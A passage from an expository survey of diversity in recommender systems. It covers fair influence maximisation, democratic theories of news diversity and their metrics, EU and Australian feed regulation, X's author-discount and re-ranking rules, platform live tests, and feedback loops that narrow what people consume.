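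The losses were much smaller in real networks. Tsang and colleagues used four networks of 60 to 70 homeless young people from HIV prevention work, and divided them by birth sex, gender identity, race or sexual orientation. Fair selection reduced total reach by roughly 5 to 13 percent, while ordinary greedy selection almost entirely missed one of the groups defined by sexual orientation. In simulated networks of 500 people in California, pursuing the worst-off goal reduced total reach by more than 28 percent when people were grouped by region.

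They also tested a milder standard, under which each group must get at least the reach it could achieve alone with its proportional share of the starting people. A poorly connected group is then guaranteed less reach, so the program doesn't spend most of its budget on people who can't pass the message on. Enforcing this standard reduced violations of it by about 55 to 65 percent compared with ordinary greedy selection.

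*Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (Rui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method that uses the fact that reach within each single community is submodular. The paper attributes the worst-off goal's failure to be submodular to influence that crosses between communities, but the four-person example fails without any links. The method makes a greedy list of starting people for each community, then merges the lists. Taking people from each list in turn guarantees about 63 percent of the optimum divided by the number of communities, so roughly 32 percent for two. Another version takes, at each step, the next person from whichever list raises the minimum reach most. The paper proves a guarantee of about 63 percent for this version when no links join the communities, but it also has to break ties in favour of the least-reached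 community, or it can get stuck as plain greedy selection can.

The second version usually did better in tests. The table gives the total reach it lost compared with a method that ignores fairness.

| Network and groups | Smallest group | Loss with 10 starting people | Loss with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 simulated Californians, by gender | 49% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Proteins, by category | 3.2% | 21.9% | 14.7% |
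| University of Vermont on Facebook, by role | 12% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Twitch users, by age | 47% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

A small group can be easy to reach. University staff are only 12 percent of the Vermont network, but the network's members have so many links that messages cross between staff and students. On the Twitch network, with 168,000 users and 6.8 million links, the method took 45 minutes to choose 50 people, while direct greedy selection took 14 hours.

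## Deciding what counts as different: categories, weights and law

The scores in the preceding sections all start from labels already attached to the items, such as topics, leanings or communities. Suppose a news app shows a reader six articles about a parliament's vote for a carbon tax, each from a different publisher. If the app counts publishers, the list scores 6 out of 6. If it counts topics, the list scores 1, the lowest possible. If it counts viewpoints, someone has to read the articles to find the score, because all six publishers may have printed the same agency report, or each may have asked a different person what the tax will do.

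Audits of news services often count publishers because outsiders can do so easily. *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) describes several such audits. Over six days, 11 outlets supplied 86 percent of the articles on Google News in Germany. On Apple News, three sources supplied more than 45 percent of the stories in a section chosen by algorithm, and three supplied 24 percent in a section chosen by editors. These figures show which publishers get the traffic, but an audit that only counts publishers would rate the six tax articles as fully diverse even if all six were the same agency report.

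### What theories of democracy ask for

Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018), in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, argue that the definition of diverse exposure depends on its purpose. On the liberal view, diverse exposure gives individuals more choice and helps them find what they want. On the deliberative view, it lets citizens compare arguments and form a reasoned opinion. On the adversarial view, it challenges established opinion by making marginalised voices visible.

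Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, turn a similar scheme into measures for news. They call the adversarial view "critical" and add a participatory model, in which the media equip citizens to take part in public life. They don't rank the models, and they leave the choice to each media company.

To compare the models, suppose that 60 percent of the available articles about the vote support the tax, 30 percent oppose it, and 10 percent favour exempting rural households, a view the press seldom reports. Vrijenhoek and colleagues measure Representation by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a target mix of opinions and the mix on the reader's list. For a list of fixed length, minimising this divergence means maximising a weighted sum of logarithms, as in Steck's calibration. Each model then leads to a set function of roughly this kind.

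| Theory | Score of a list S |
|---|---|
| Liberal | sum over the reader's interests c of u_c × log n_c(S) |
| Participatory | sum over views v of p_v × log n_v(S), plus w_e for each major event e that S covers |
| Deliberative | sum over views v of log n_v(S), all with equal weight |
| Critical | sum over views v of (1/p_v) × log n_v(S), plus β × √m(S) |

Here n is the number of articles in a category, u_c is the share of interest c in the reader's past reading, p_v is the share of view v among the available articles, and m(S) is the number of mentions of people from minority groups. The event weights w_e are the same for every reader, and β sets the importance of minority voices. As before, each logarithm needs a small constant inside it.

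The event weights and the minority term are additions that express the theories' other demands as submodular functions. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say only that the critical model inverts the distribution of opinions, and 1/p_v is one way to do that. When there are six places to fill and only the view terms are used, the three models that set a target for viewpoints each choose a different list. The table gives the divergence of each list from each target, where 0 is a perfect match.

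| Supporting, opposing, exempting | Participatory target | Deliberative target | Critical target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

All four scores are submodular, so submodularity gives no reason to prefer one over another.

The liberal model has no target for society's opinions. Someone who has read only articles in favour of the tax gets six more of them, on the assumption that people know best what they need. Helberger and colleagues add that a liberal recommender should make people aware of other options and let them change its settings. Readers could then set the weights u_c themselves. Vrijenhoek and colleagues also apply calibration to an article's difficulty, so that a reader who knows a lot about politics but little about medicine gets technical articles on politics and simple ones on medicine.

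### Shared events and minority voices

Under the participatory model, people should hear about the same events even if they read different articles. Vrijenhoek and colleagues use a metric called Fragmentation to measure how far a system falls short of this. It compares the stories on two readers' lists and gives the most weight to those at the top.

Fragmentation = 1 − (1 − s) × (sum over depths d of s^(d − 1) × A_d)

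A_d is the share of stories that the two lists have in common in their first d places, and s, between 0 and 1, sets how fast attention fades down the list. At s = 0.5, Fragmentation is 0.31 for two long lists that share only their first story and 0.81 for two that share only their second. If six readers each see a different one of the six tax articles and nothing else, Fragmentation is 0 when the system compares stories and 1 when it compares articles.

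Overlap between readers' lists is supermodular, because showing Ana a story adds overlap only if Ben has seen it too. An editor who wants overlap can get much the same result with a coverage function by giving each major event the same weight for every reader, as in the participatory row of the table.

The deliberative model has a similar difficulty. Helberger and colleagues describe it as bringing different viewpoints into contact, but the sum of logarithms leaves out the extra value of pairing two articles with different views unless the designer treats them as one item.

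In the critical model, it also matters who is speaking. The Alternative Voices measure is

(q⁺/p⁺) / (q⁻/p⁻),

where q⁺ and p⁺ count mentions of people from minority groups in the recommendations and in all available articles, and q⁻ and p⁻ count mentions of everybody else. If the available articles mention 40 people from minority groups and 160 others, and the list mentions 3 and 9, the score is 1.33, so the list gives minorities more than their share. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite reading, but the formula and the paper's own summary agree that a higher score means more minority presence.) Vrijenhoek and colleagues concede that a mention may be hostile or come from somebody else's perspective. An article in which a minister blames rural protesters for a blockade would count as much as one written by a protester.

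Helberger and colleagues suggest that recommending less popular items could serve the adversarial view, if marginal opinions are found among them. Unpopularity is a weak proxy for marginal opinion, because most unpopular items probably don't express one. Helberger and colleagues also doubt that the market will produce adversarial recommenders, and suggest that public service and non-profit media do so.

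### Who draws the categories

Suppose an editor splits opposition to the tax into two equally common views, that it costs too much and that it is too weak to cut emissions. Under the participatory weights, opponents still get 30 percent of the places, because the two new shares add up to the old one. Under equal weights, their share rises from 33 to 50 percent, and under inverse weights from 22 to 53 percent. Anyone who can define the categories can change the mix of views in a deliberative or critical feed without changing the formula. Vrijenhoek and colleagues mention a related limitation, that their divergence treats every pair of categories as equally different.

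It also matters whether a system applies the target to each reader or to all readers together. Vrijenhoek and colleagues write that no single list has to cover the full spectrum, as long as all recommendations together do. But their formula scores each reader's list and averages the results. That makes it the better guide for anyone worried about filter bubbles, because a system that shows half the readers only supporting articles and the other half only opposing ones gets a very poor score.

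RADio, a later framework by Vrijenhoek and others, puts the measures on a common scale. According to *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025), the original five were not uniform and mostly ignored the order of the list, and RADio fixes both faults. Scores run from 0 for no divergence to 1 for the maximum, and *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) stresses that neither end is good or bad in itself. A participatory editor wants a low Representation score. *D-RDW* (2025), which presents a news recommender based on random walks, aims for high divergence because its dataset mentions political parties and positive or negative emotions in unequal amounts.

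Different measures can share a name. In *Democratizing News Recommenders*, the Alternative Voices measure compares the frames of the recommended articles with those in the reader's history. A frame is the angle from which an article presents a subject, such as the cost of a tax or its effect on the climate. Under this definition, the largest newspaper in the country would count as an alternative voice for a reader of small protest papers.

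### Labels and their errors

Vrijenhoek and colleagues call placing opinions in relation to each other "extremely complex, even for humans". They suggest using political parties as a stand-in, by finding politicians' names in the text and looking up their parties. D-RDW's evaluation likewise relies on party mentions and sentiment. The stand-in could easily fail for the six tax articles. All six probably quote the finance minister, including any that attack her, and an article that quoted only farmers would have no party to look up. Frames aren't a reliable stand-in for opinions either, since two articles about the cost of the tax can disagree about whether it is worth paying.

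A diversity function favours the articles that even a good labeller is most likely to mislabel. Suppose a labeller is right 90 percent of the time and divides its errors evenly between the other two labels. Given 100 articles in the same proportions as before, on average it marks 13.5 as arguing for a rural exemption, and only 9 of those do.

| Labeller's accuracy | Articles that argue for an exemption | Share of "exemption" labels that are right |
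|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 of 100 | 67% |
| 90% | 2 of 100 | 27% |
| 99% | 2 of 100 | 80% |

In the first case, labels of support for the tax are right 96 percent of the time, but a critical recommender that gives four of its six places to the exemption would fill, on average, more than one of those four with articles that argue something else. Its score would not show the error. The problem gets worse as a view gets rarer, so bad labels most affect the critical theory, which gives marginal views the most weight.

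A language model can label every new article for viewpoint, which few newsrooms could do by hand. The diversity calculation is the same whether the labels come from a person, a list of names or a language model. Overall accuracy depends little on rare categories, so a designer has to check the labels for those categories separately, on articles that the recommender chose.

### What readers notice

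Readers may not notice the variety that a formula measures. In *Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations*, Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2023) compared several versions of the average-similarity measure with more than 500 participants' judgements of how varied lists of films and recipes were. The measure can match those judgements well, but this depends on how the designer calculates similarity, so the researchers recommend testing each version with people in the setting where it will be used. Variety is easier to judge in films and recipes than in news, because a reader can't see an article's viewpoint without reading at least part of it, so the tax list could look varied at a glance because of its six publishers' logos.

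Helberger and colleagues report a representative Dutch survey in which most people said they valued being broadly informed, and expected this more from public service and online news media than from commercial broadcasters and social media. These survey answers are weak evidence of what people would click on.

Some readers would still object to a platform that adds opposing articles to their feed. In 2013 the UK House of Lords concluded that policy should consider what people consume but intervene only in what is on offer. Helberger and colleagues answer that news services already steer their readers, and that a person without good options isn't free in any useful sense. They adopt a distinction between open and hidden nudges. An open nudge might tell a reader that everything she has read on the tax supports it. This prompts her to think, and she can ignore it. A hidden nudge, such as re-ranking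 her list without telling her, gives her no such chance and is harder to defend.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, regulates recommender systems without prescribing what they recommend. Article 27 requires online platforms, other than small ones, to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria behind their rankings and any options users have to change them. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict, for example, a person's interests or behaviour.

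Articles 34 and 35 come closest to a duty of diversity. At least once a year, the same large companies must assess the risks that their services create, including risks to media pluralism, civic discourse and elections. They must then take reasonable measures against those risks, and the listed measures include changing the recommender. A platform that found its feed was narrowing political debate would have to respond, perhaps by diversifying the feed. But the law sets no minimum level of diversity, and it doesn't specify whether diversity means a variety of publishers, topics or viewpoints. A platform could comply with Article 38 by showing everyone the most popular posts, even if they were all about one event.

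The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, mainly protects publishers. Article 3 requires member states to respect people's right to a plurality of editorially independent media content. Under Article 18, a very large platform must normally give a recognised publisher its reasons and 24 hours to reply before removing or restricting the publisher's content for breaking the platform's terms. From May 2027, Article 20 will let people change the default settings that control access to television and radio programmes on their devices. These rules help keep the six publishers available, but the Act doesn't require anyone to show a reader more than one argument about the tax.

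An older European rule came closer to regulating exposure. Helberger and colleagues note that the Access Directive let member states regulate how electronic programme guides, the on-screen lists of television channels, presented their contents, partly to make public service programmes easy to find. The rule concerned the prominence of one kind of broadcaster, so a guide could follow it without offering any variety of viewpoint.

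Australia has chosen to regulate the default feed. In September 2026, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells announced in *My feed, My Way* that platforms would have to ask new and existing users whether they want to see personalised recommendations first or the friends and creators they follow. Parliament passed the wider Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

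The plan doesn't go as far as a move to chronological feeds, though people often describe it that way. The official announcement doesn't mention date order, and GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) notes that the choice determines which accounts supply the posts but not their order. The Nightly's *Social media laws* described the alternative feed as chronological, and reported that the minister, Anika Wells, had refused to make the personalised feed opt-in by default.

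The details depend on rules that the minister can now make. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), lets the minister require "user empowerment tools", which give people control over features such as recommendations. It defines a recommender feature as one that selects material using any information linked to a user's account. Read literally, this definition would include a feed of followed accounts, because the list of those accounts is linked to the user's account.

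The Australian duty of care does not deal with diversity in any other way either. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argued that the draft defined a safe online environment so narrowly, in terms of harmful content and conduct, that it would hardly cover risks to democracy or media freedom.

### Date order and variety

A chronological feed sorts posts by an additive score, with recency in place of relevance, so accounts get space in proportion to how often they post. If a reader follows six publishers, and one publishes 60 articles a day while the others publish 12 each, the first fills half the feed. On the day of the vote, all six publish within the hour, and the top of the feed is six articles about the tax.

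Showing posts in date order removes the filter bubble in the strict sense, because no algorithm selects them by predicted interest. It does not remove an echo chamber that the reader has built. Someone who follows only papers that support the tax will still see only support for it.

A feed can be diverse without a profile of the user. A news app could show everyone the same list, with two articles for each viewpoint on each major event, and satisfy Article 38 without using any personal data. The two-article rule would be harder to enforce than date order, which a regulator can check from the time stamps alone, because the regulator would first have to agree with the platform on what the viewpoints are.

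## Diversity rules in working platforms and what live tests found

Platforms built variety rules into their systems for commercial reasons, long before any regulator took an interest in the default feed. David Goldberg of eBay gave a typical reason in *Diversity in Search*, a post on the company's engineering blog. Goldberg imagines a search that returns 20 Sony items and 20 Panasonic items, where every Sony item has a very slightly higher estimated chance of a sale. Sorting by that score fills the first 20 places with Sony, so anyone who stops at the first page sees no Panasonic items.

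### Repeated authors on X

X's code has a rule for the same problem with authors in place of brands. It sorts the candidate posts by score and multiplies each further post by the same author by

(1 − floor) × decayⁿ + floor,

where n is the number of higher-scoring posts by that author. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the multipliers in the August 2026 release are 100, 62.5, 43.75 and 34 percent, and they never drop below 25 percent. A decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25 produce these numbers. The part above the floor halves each time.

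If all of an author's posts have a score of 1, the multipliers for n posts add up to 0.25n + 1.5 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), which is a concave function of n. The last column of the table shows what each post would add if the total were √n instead.

| Post by the same author | Multiplier | Running total | Gain under a square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.63 | 1.63 | 0.41 |
| 3rd | 0.44 | 2.06 | 0.32 |
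| 4th | 0.34 | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| 5th | 0.30 | 2.70 | 0.24 |
| 8th | 0.26 | 3.49 | 0.18 |

X's rule discounts an author's repeated posts less than the square root does at every step, and the floor matters most for very active accounts. A hundred equally good posts from one author total 26.5 with the floor, whereas without it the total could never exceed 2, however much the author posted.

The rule is also submodular when posts have different scores, as long as no score is negative. An author's discounted total equals 0.25 times the sum of all their posts' scores, plus 0.375 times the best score, plus 0.1875 times the sum of the best two, and so on, with the factor halving each time. The sum of the best two scores has diminishing returns because a new post adds only the difference between its score and that of the post it displaces, and in a larger set the displaced post's score is at least as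 high. The same holds for any other number of best posts. Since each post has one author, sorting by discounted score is the greedy algorithm for this function, and it finds the best possible list.

That exactness depends on nothing else changing the scores afterwards. But after the author discount, X multiplies scores by 0.75 for posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow and for replies and reposts from accounts the reader does follow. Suppose a followed author has a reply scoring 1.00 and an original post scoring 0.95. The reply comes first and keeps its full score, the author discount cuts the original to 0.59, and then the second multiplier cuts the reply to 0.75. In the opposite order, the original would keep its 0.95 and the reply would drop to 0.47.

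The rule's effect on the seven posts depends on who wrote them. If one person wrote all four politics posts and three other people wrote the rest, the politics posts score 0.9, 0.5, 0.31 and 0.21 after the discount, and the top four are A, B, E and F. If four different people wrote the politics posts, the discount does nothing and the feed is all politics.

This rule is older than the current system. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a guide to the code the company released before the rewrite, lists the same first three multipliers. X published new code in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). The formula quoted in skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring* has named settings for the decay and the floor but no values. The formula was the same in May, when Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, found that the system reads its weights from settings that engineers can change without touching the code. The August release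 added the parameters, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot.

Published values can go out of date quickly. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an outside reader of the code, counted 211 changed files in the early December 2026 release. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" had changed four times since August, from −43.2 to −55.72. His list of changes doesn't include the author discount, and he still advises against publishing three posts back to back.

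### Similar posts and single threads

The author discount can't detect when ten different people make the same joke. To address this, X has added a determinantal re-ranker, which favours sets of posts that differ from each other. Bessi found it in the May code, in an experimental ranking service that was switched off for most traffic. By August it was part of the main sequence of adjustments and applied to roughly the top 150 posts. The balance between score and variety was set to 0.65, on a scale from 0 (only variety counts) to 1 (only score counts).

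One common way to write this balance is

θ × (total score) + (1 − θ) × log(determinant of the similarity table).

With θ at 0.65 and the similarities used earlier for the seven posts, adding the best post at each step gives A, B, E and then C. Science gets one of the four places, compared with none when sorting by score and at least one under most of the other functions. This is only an illustration, since the effect of θ depends on the scale of the scores, and X's scores are on a different scale.

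After choosing the posts, X puts them back in order of their original scores. The example feed therefore becomes A, B, C, E, with the science post last. The re-ranker affects which posts get into the feed but does little to break up a run of similar posts at the top, and people who stop early will see only those. X also has to place advertisements next to content that advertisers accept, and its default method can reorder the ordinary posts to do so.

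Another rule keeps only the highest-scoring post from each conversation. In the greedy algorithm, this is a limit of one item per group. It prevents a long argument from filling the feed, but if the accusation against a minister scores higher than the minister's reply, it also removes the reply, even though the two posts are worth more together than separately. If the reply scores higher, X shows it with the accusation.

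Mick reports that X has also written a rule that would show only the best-scoring post when several accounts post the same image, but hasn't turned it on. X already reserves some space for smaller accounts. By Mick's reading, it can try out a new original post from an account with fewer than 50,000 followers at around sixteenth place in strangers' feeds, but only during the post's first two hours or 200 views, and only with people who read its language.

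All these rules are based on authors, threads, images or the similarity of posts, and none on viewpoint. A reader could see 35 posts by 35 people who all hold the same opinion, and the author discount would have no effect. The re-ranker could make this worse. If its similarity measure mainly picks up subject matter, it would treat posts for and against the carbon tax as near-duplicates and penalise the second one.

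Critics of X have mostly objected to what its ranking rewards. An expert comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that a model trained on likes, replies and reposts learns to favour content that provokes quick reactions, and that populist and right-wing actors get a disproportionate share of those reactions. The comment is an opinion and doesn't measure this mechanism, but a separate experiment on X, described in Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), found shifts towards conservative views. If the comment is right, limiting each author's share would spread the same kind of post over more authors.

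### YouTube, Amazon and Pinterest

The best-known determinantal system is YouTube's. Mark Wilhelm and colleagues described it in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (2018). YouTube already used simple rules to space out similar videos, and the team considered these a poor model of how much variety people want. They replaced them with a table in which each video has a quality score q and each pair of videos has a distance D. The entry for videos i and j is

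α × q_i × q_j × exp(−D_ij / 2σ²),

and the entry for a video with itself is q². The number α sets how strongly similar videos repel each other, and σ sets how close two videos must be to count as similar. With two identical videos of quality 1, the determinant is 1 − α², so at α = 0.5 a duplicate costs a quarter of the value and at α = 1 it costs everything.

The team fitted these numbers to records of what people had watched from earlier homepages, so viewers' behaviour determined the penalty for similarity. The system then filled the homepage one window at a time, greedily choosing a small group of videos, placing them and repeating this with the rest. In tests on live homepage traffic, satisfaction rose in both the short and long term.

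Amazon had tested a more direct use of submodular functions two years earlier in Stream, a page of product pictures for shoppers with nothing particular in mind. *Adaptive, Personalized Diversity for Visual Discovery* (2016), by Choon Hui Teo and colleagues, describes a statistical model that estimates how appealing each product is and how uncertain that estimate is. A submodular function then re-ranks the top products so that one category doesn't dominate, and the system learns from each shopper's behaviour how much weight to give each category. On live traffic, the share of products that people clicked on and the length of their sessions both rose strongly.

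The Amazon test changed several things together, so the gain can't be credited to diversity alone. A better estimate of appeal would also raise clicks. Category weights learned from behaviour share a weakness with calibration, since a shopper who has only clicked on shoes gives the system little reason to show her lamps.

Newer systems still handle variety in a separate step. *Feed diversification*, an unofficial digest on sysdesign-wiki, summarises an engineering post that Pinterest published in April 2026. Pinterest balances its home feed after ranking and measures visual, topical and semantic variety over the whole feed. According to the digest, the most similar candidates often get the highest ranking scores but lead users to end their sessions. Visual variety matters on a site made of pictures because ten photographs of white kitchens can belong to ten different topics and still look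 like the same post.

Some systems, such as Kuaishou's OneRec, use a single generative model to write the whole list, which leaves no obvious place to add a separate diversity rule. A designer who wants variety has to build it into the training instead, where it is harder for an outsider to find than a line of code with a decay and a floor.

### Variety on the screen and variety in the headphones

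A diversity function scores the list that the system shows, but people may play a much narrower selection from it. Suppose an app recommends ten podcasts from five categories and the listener plays only the three about crime, so her listening covers one category. If the app replaces two of the crime podcasts with history podcasts, she may try those or just play fewer podcasts.

In two large projects, Spotify has let researchers study what its users listen to. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on about 900,000 users in 17 countries. One group received podcast recommendations personalised from their music listening, and the other was recommended podcasts popular with people of similar age and background.

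| Outcome of personalising | Change |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams | +28.9% |
| Variety in what the average person streamed | −11.5% |
| Variety across everyone's streams together | +6.0% |

So personalisation made each listener's podcasts more alike and increased the differences between listeners. This is the "specialist list for each" pattern from the two-reader example, measured in what people played. Personalisation also changed what people streamed in parts of the app outside the experiment, so some of the narrowing carried over into their own choices.

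The experiment is strong evidence about personalised recommendations that aim only to increase listening, because people were randomly assigned to get them. It is weaker evidence about diversity rules, because neither group had one. It also had no group without recommendations, so it doesn't show whether people would have listened more widely without them. Some of the difference may be specific to podcasts, which were new to many music listeners, since a person's first few podcasts are likely to be similar.

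*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) placed millions of songs on a map according to who listens to them and measured how spread out each user's songs were. Users with more varied listening were more likely to stay with the service and to start paying for it. Listening that came from recommendations was less varied than listening that people chose themselves, and users whose taste broadened over time did so by relying less on recommendations.

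These are correlations, so they don't show that a music service would keep more customers by pushing variety. People who love music probably explore more and also keep their subscriptions, and showing jazz to someone who wants only metal won't turn him into that kind of listener. But in the one part of the study that used random assignment, recommendations worked better for users with narrow tastes than for users with broad ones. A team that looks only at how well recommendations perform will therefore see its best results among the users with the least varied listening.

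Measuring the variety of what people consume requires a definition of variety. *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify*, by Mok, Way and colleagues, distinguishes between discovering entirely new music and refreshing one's listening habits. Somebody who goes back to the folk records she played two years ago has changed her listening without discovering anything new. Her listening would count as more varied if measured over this month alone, but not over her whole history.

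### Clicks this week and visits next month

A live test, or A/B test, gives two random groups of users different versions of a system and compares their behavior. Teams usually measure clicks, because clicks arrive within hours. Return visits take weeks to measure and vary a lot from person to person, so detecting a small change takes many more users.

The two measures can give opposite results for a diversity rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people click 5.0 times per visit without the rule and 4.8 times with it, but visit 20 times a month without it and 22 times with it. A one-day test would find a 4 percent loss in clicks per visit, but over the month the diverse feed would get 105.6 clicks per person instead of 100. In experiments by Woolley and Sharif, people who had watched several similar videos were more likely to choose another. This gives a reason to expect such a gap,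 since a run of similar items raises the chance of the next click whether or not people come back.

Clicks per visit can mislead even in a long test. If a repetitive feed drives away people who are easily bored, those who remain are the ones who like it, so clicks per visit can stay high. A team can avoid this error by counting everyone assigned to each version, including those who never returned.

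This makes YouTube's long-term result more informative than Amazon's about whether people want variety. Clicks and session length both describe a single visit, and a more absorbing page can raise both without bringing anyone back. But viewers can be satisfied with a video service and still be in a filter bubble. A viewer who gets a cooking video between two football videos may be happier and return more often without coming across an opinion she disagrees with.

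Companies also choose which live tests to publish. They would rarely publish a test in which a diversity rule lowered revenue, so the typical effect of such rules is probably smaller than the published gains suggest. The two Spotify results are less favorable to the company, and both came from collaborations with university researchers.

X has published its rules but not the tests behind them. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) argued that the January code wasn't open in a way that would help anyone understand how the platform works. X partly addressed that complaint in its August release by adding the numbers. An outsider can now calculate that an author's fifth post keeps 30 percent of its score, but only X can compare the feeds of people with and without the discount to measure how many more authors people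 read because of it.

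## How exposure changes when recommendations feed on past clicks

A live test compares two feeds for a few weeks, but the clicks people make in those weeks also shape the next version of the feed. The system shows some items, the person clicks on a few, the system raises its estimates for similar items, and the next selection contains more of them. Items that are never shown can't get clicks, so a feed can narrow over months even if each day's list looks reasonable.

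### When interest runs to an extreme

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a loop that changes the reader's interests as well as the system's estimates. A number μ describes her interest in a topic and is negative if she dislikes the topic. In the simulations, she clicks on a post about the topic with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click raises μ by a small amount δ, and ignoring the post lowers it by δ.

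Jiang and colleagues prove that μ goes to plus or minus infinity if the topic keeps appearing, no single step exceeds some fixed size, and the average step satisfies

- average change in μ > ε whenever μ is high enough,
- average change in μ < −ε whenever μ is low enough,

for some positive ε. (They also assume that μ always has some chance of moving further out.) The click rule meets these conditions when δ is positive, because its average change is δ × (2 × click probability − 1). This is close to δ for a keen reader and close to −δ for one who dislikes the topic.

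Suppose δ is 0.5 and a reader starts with an interest of 0.5 in politics, 0.3 in science and −0.5 in sport. Each round, the system shows one politics post because politics has the highest score, and one sport post for variety. The table shows the average change, though a real reader's interest would jump up or down by 0.5 each time.

| Round | Interest in politics | Chance of a click | Interest in sport | Chance of a click |
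|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 62% | −0.50 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 65% | −0.62 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 68% | −0.77 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 72% | −0.96 | 28% |
| 5 | 1.18 | 76% | −1.18 | 24% |
| 6 | 1.45 | 81% | −1.45 | 19% |

Science never appears, so the reader's interest in it stays at 0.3. Although the sport posts make the feed more varied, they make her interests more lopsided, because in this model each post she ignores slightly lowers her interest in its subject.

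Jiang and colleagues also analyse a simpler rule in which interest, μ, becomes (1 + k)μ + b after each exposure. If k is positive, interest grows without limit unless it starts at exactly −b/k. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, as it might for somebody who tires of a subject. The Deezer listeners eventually tired of a song, which doesn't fit the case of unlimited growth. When Jiang and colleagues tested their models on MovieLens ratings, the result depended on how they measured interest.

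### Varied lists inside the loop

A feed can narrow even if the reader's interests never change. Suppose a reader clicks on 60 percent of the politics posts she sees and 50 percent of the science posts. Her feed starts evenly split, and each day the system calibrates it to match the proportions of the previous day's clicks. Politics gets about 55 percent of the clicks on the first day, so it gets about 55 percent of the feed on the second. The ratio of politics to science grows by a fifth every day.

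| What sets the split | Politics on day 11 | Politics in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Previous day's clicks | 86% | 100% |
| The same, with a fifth of the feed always split evenly | 65% | 66% |
| Clicks per post seen | 55% | 55% |

The first system counts clicks without adjusting for how many posts of each kind it showed, so its counts reflect exposure as well as preference. Steck's extension of calibration, which gives every genre some weight regardless of history, stops the runaway in the second row. The third row shows the split that a sum of square roots gives when relevance is a click rate. This protection depends on the click rates staying constant. At the rates in the politics and sport example, the same function would give politics 62 percent of the places in the first round and 81 percent in the sixth.

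Longer lists didn't prevent narrowing in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues. A system chose five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps, and two standard learning algorithms soon settled on nearly the same five items. According to the theorem in the paper, interest in every item must run to an extreme, but the paper's values of δ range from −0.01 to 0.01. A click lowers interest when δ is negative, so the theorem doesn't apply to about half the items, and the algorithms ended up with items with a positive δ.

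Choosing at random slowed the drift but didn't stop it. Adding random noise to a system with exact knowledge of the reader's interests even sped it up, because the noise led it to items whose appeal grew faster. The best remedies were to keep exploring and to add new items at least in proportion to the number shown, so that no item has to appear very often. A news app can easily meet that second condition for articles but not for topics, because thousands of new articles about politics don't add a new topic.

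### Narrow diets and identical diets

A feedback loop can also make people more alike. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) separates this effect from filter bubbles using two variances, which are related to individual and aggregate diversity but measure what people consume. The paper places every item on a numerical scale of genre. Variety within people is the variance of the items each person consumes, averaged over people. Difference between people is the variance of their average positions on the scale. The strength of the filter bubble is the difference between people divided by the variety within them.

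Here is the calculation for two readers, with political leaning in place of genre.

| Ana reads | Ben reads | Between people | Within people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 and −0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 25 |
| −1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| −0.1 and 0.1 | −0.1 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

In the third row, the ratio is zero because both readers have the same narrow diet. The ratio is a poor guide to what each person misses, so it is better to report the two variances separately.

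Anwar and colleagues simulated people who choose one item per round by weighing its quality against its distance from their taste, without knowing either exactly. Recommendations based on past consumption lowered the ratio, but mainly by steering everyone towards the same blockbusters, and each person's range of items hardly widened. Listing the most-consumed items in each genre worked better because it widened each person's range and also made people's choices more alike. That list resembles one a coverage function would choose. The simulated tastes were fixed, so the result doesn't show what happens when recommendations change what people like.

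### Confinement or preference

A narrow feed may be exactly what a person wants. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, try to tell the difference by asking what happens when somebody tries to get out. They used a language model to play 200 users, based on real histories of film ratings or book reviews. In one run, the instructions told the users to broaden their horizons and watch or read things outside their tastes. In the other, the same users relied on the recommender. The score, called Bubble Escape Potential, is

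(categories shown to the explorers) / (categories shown to the reliant users),

averaged over eight rounds. A low score means that trying to escape makes little difference.

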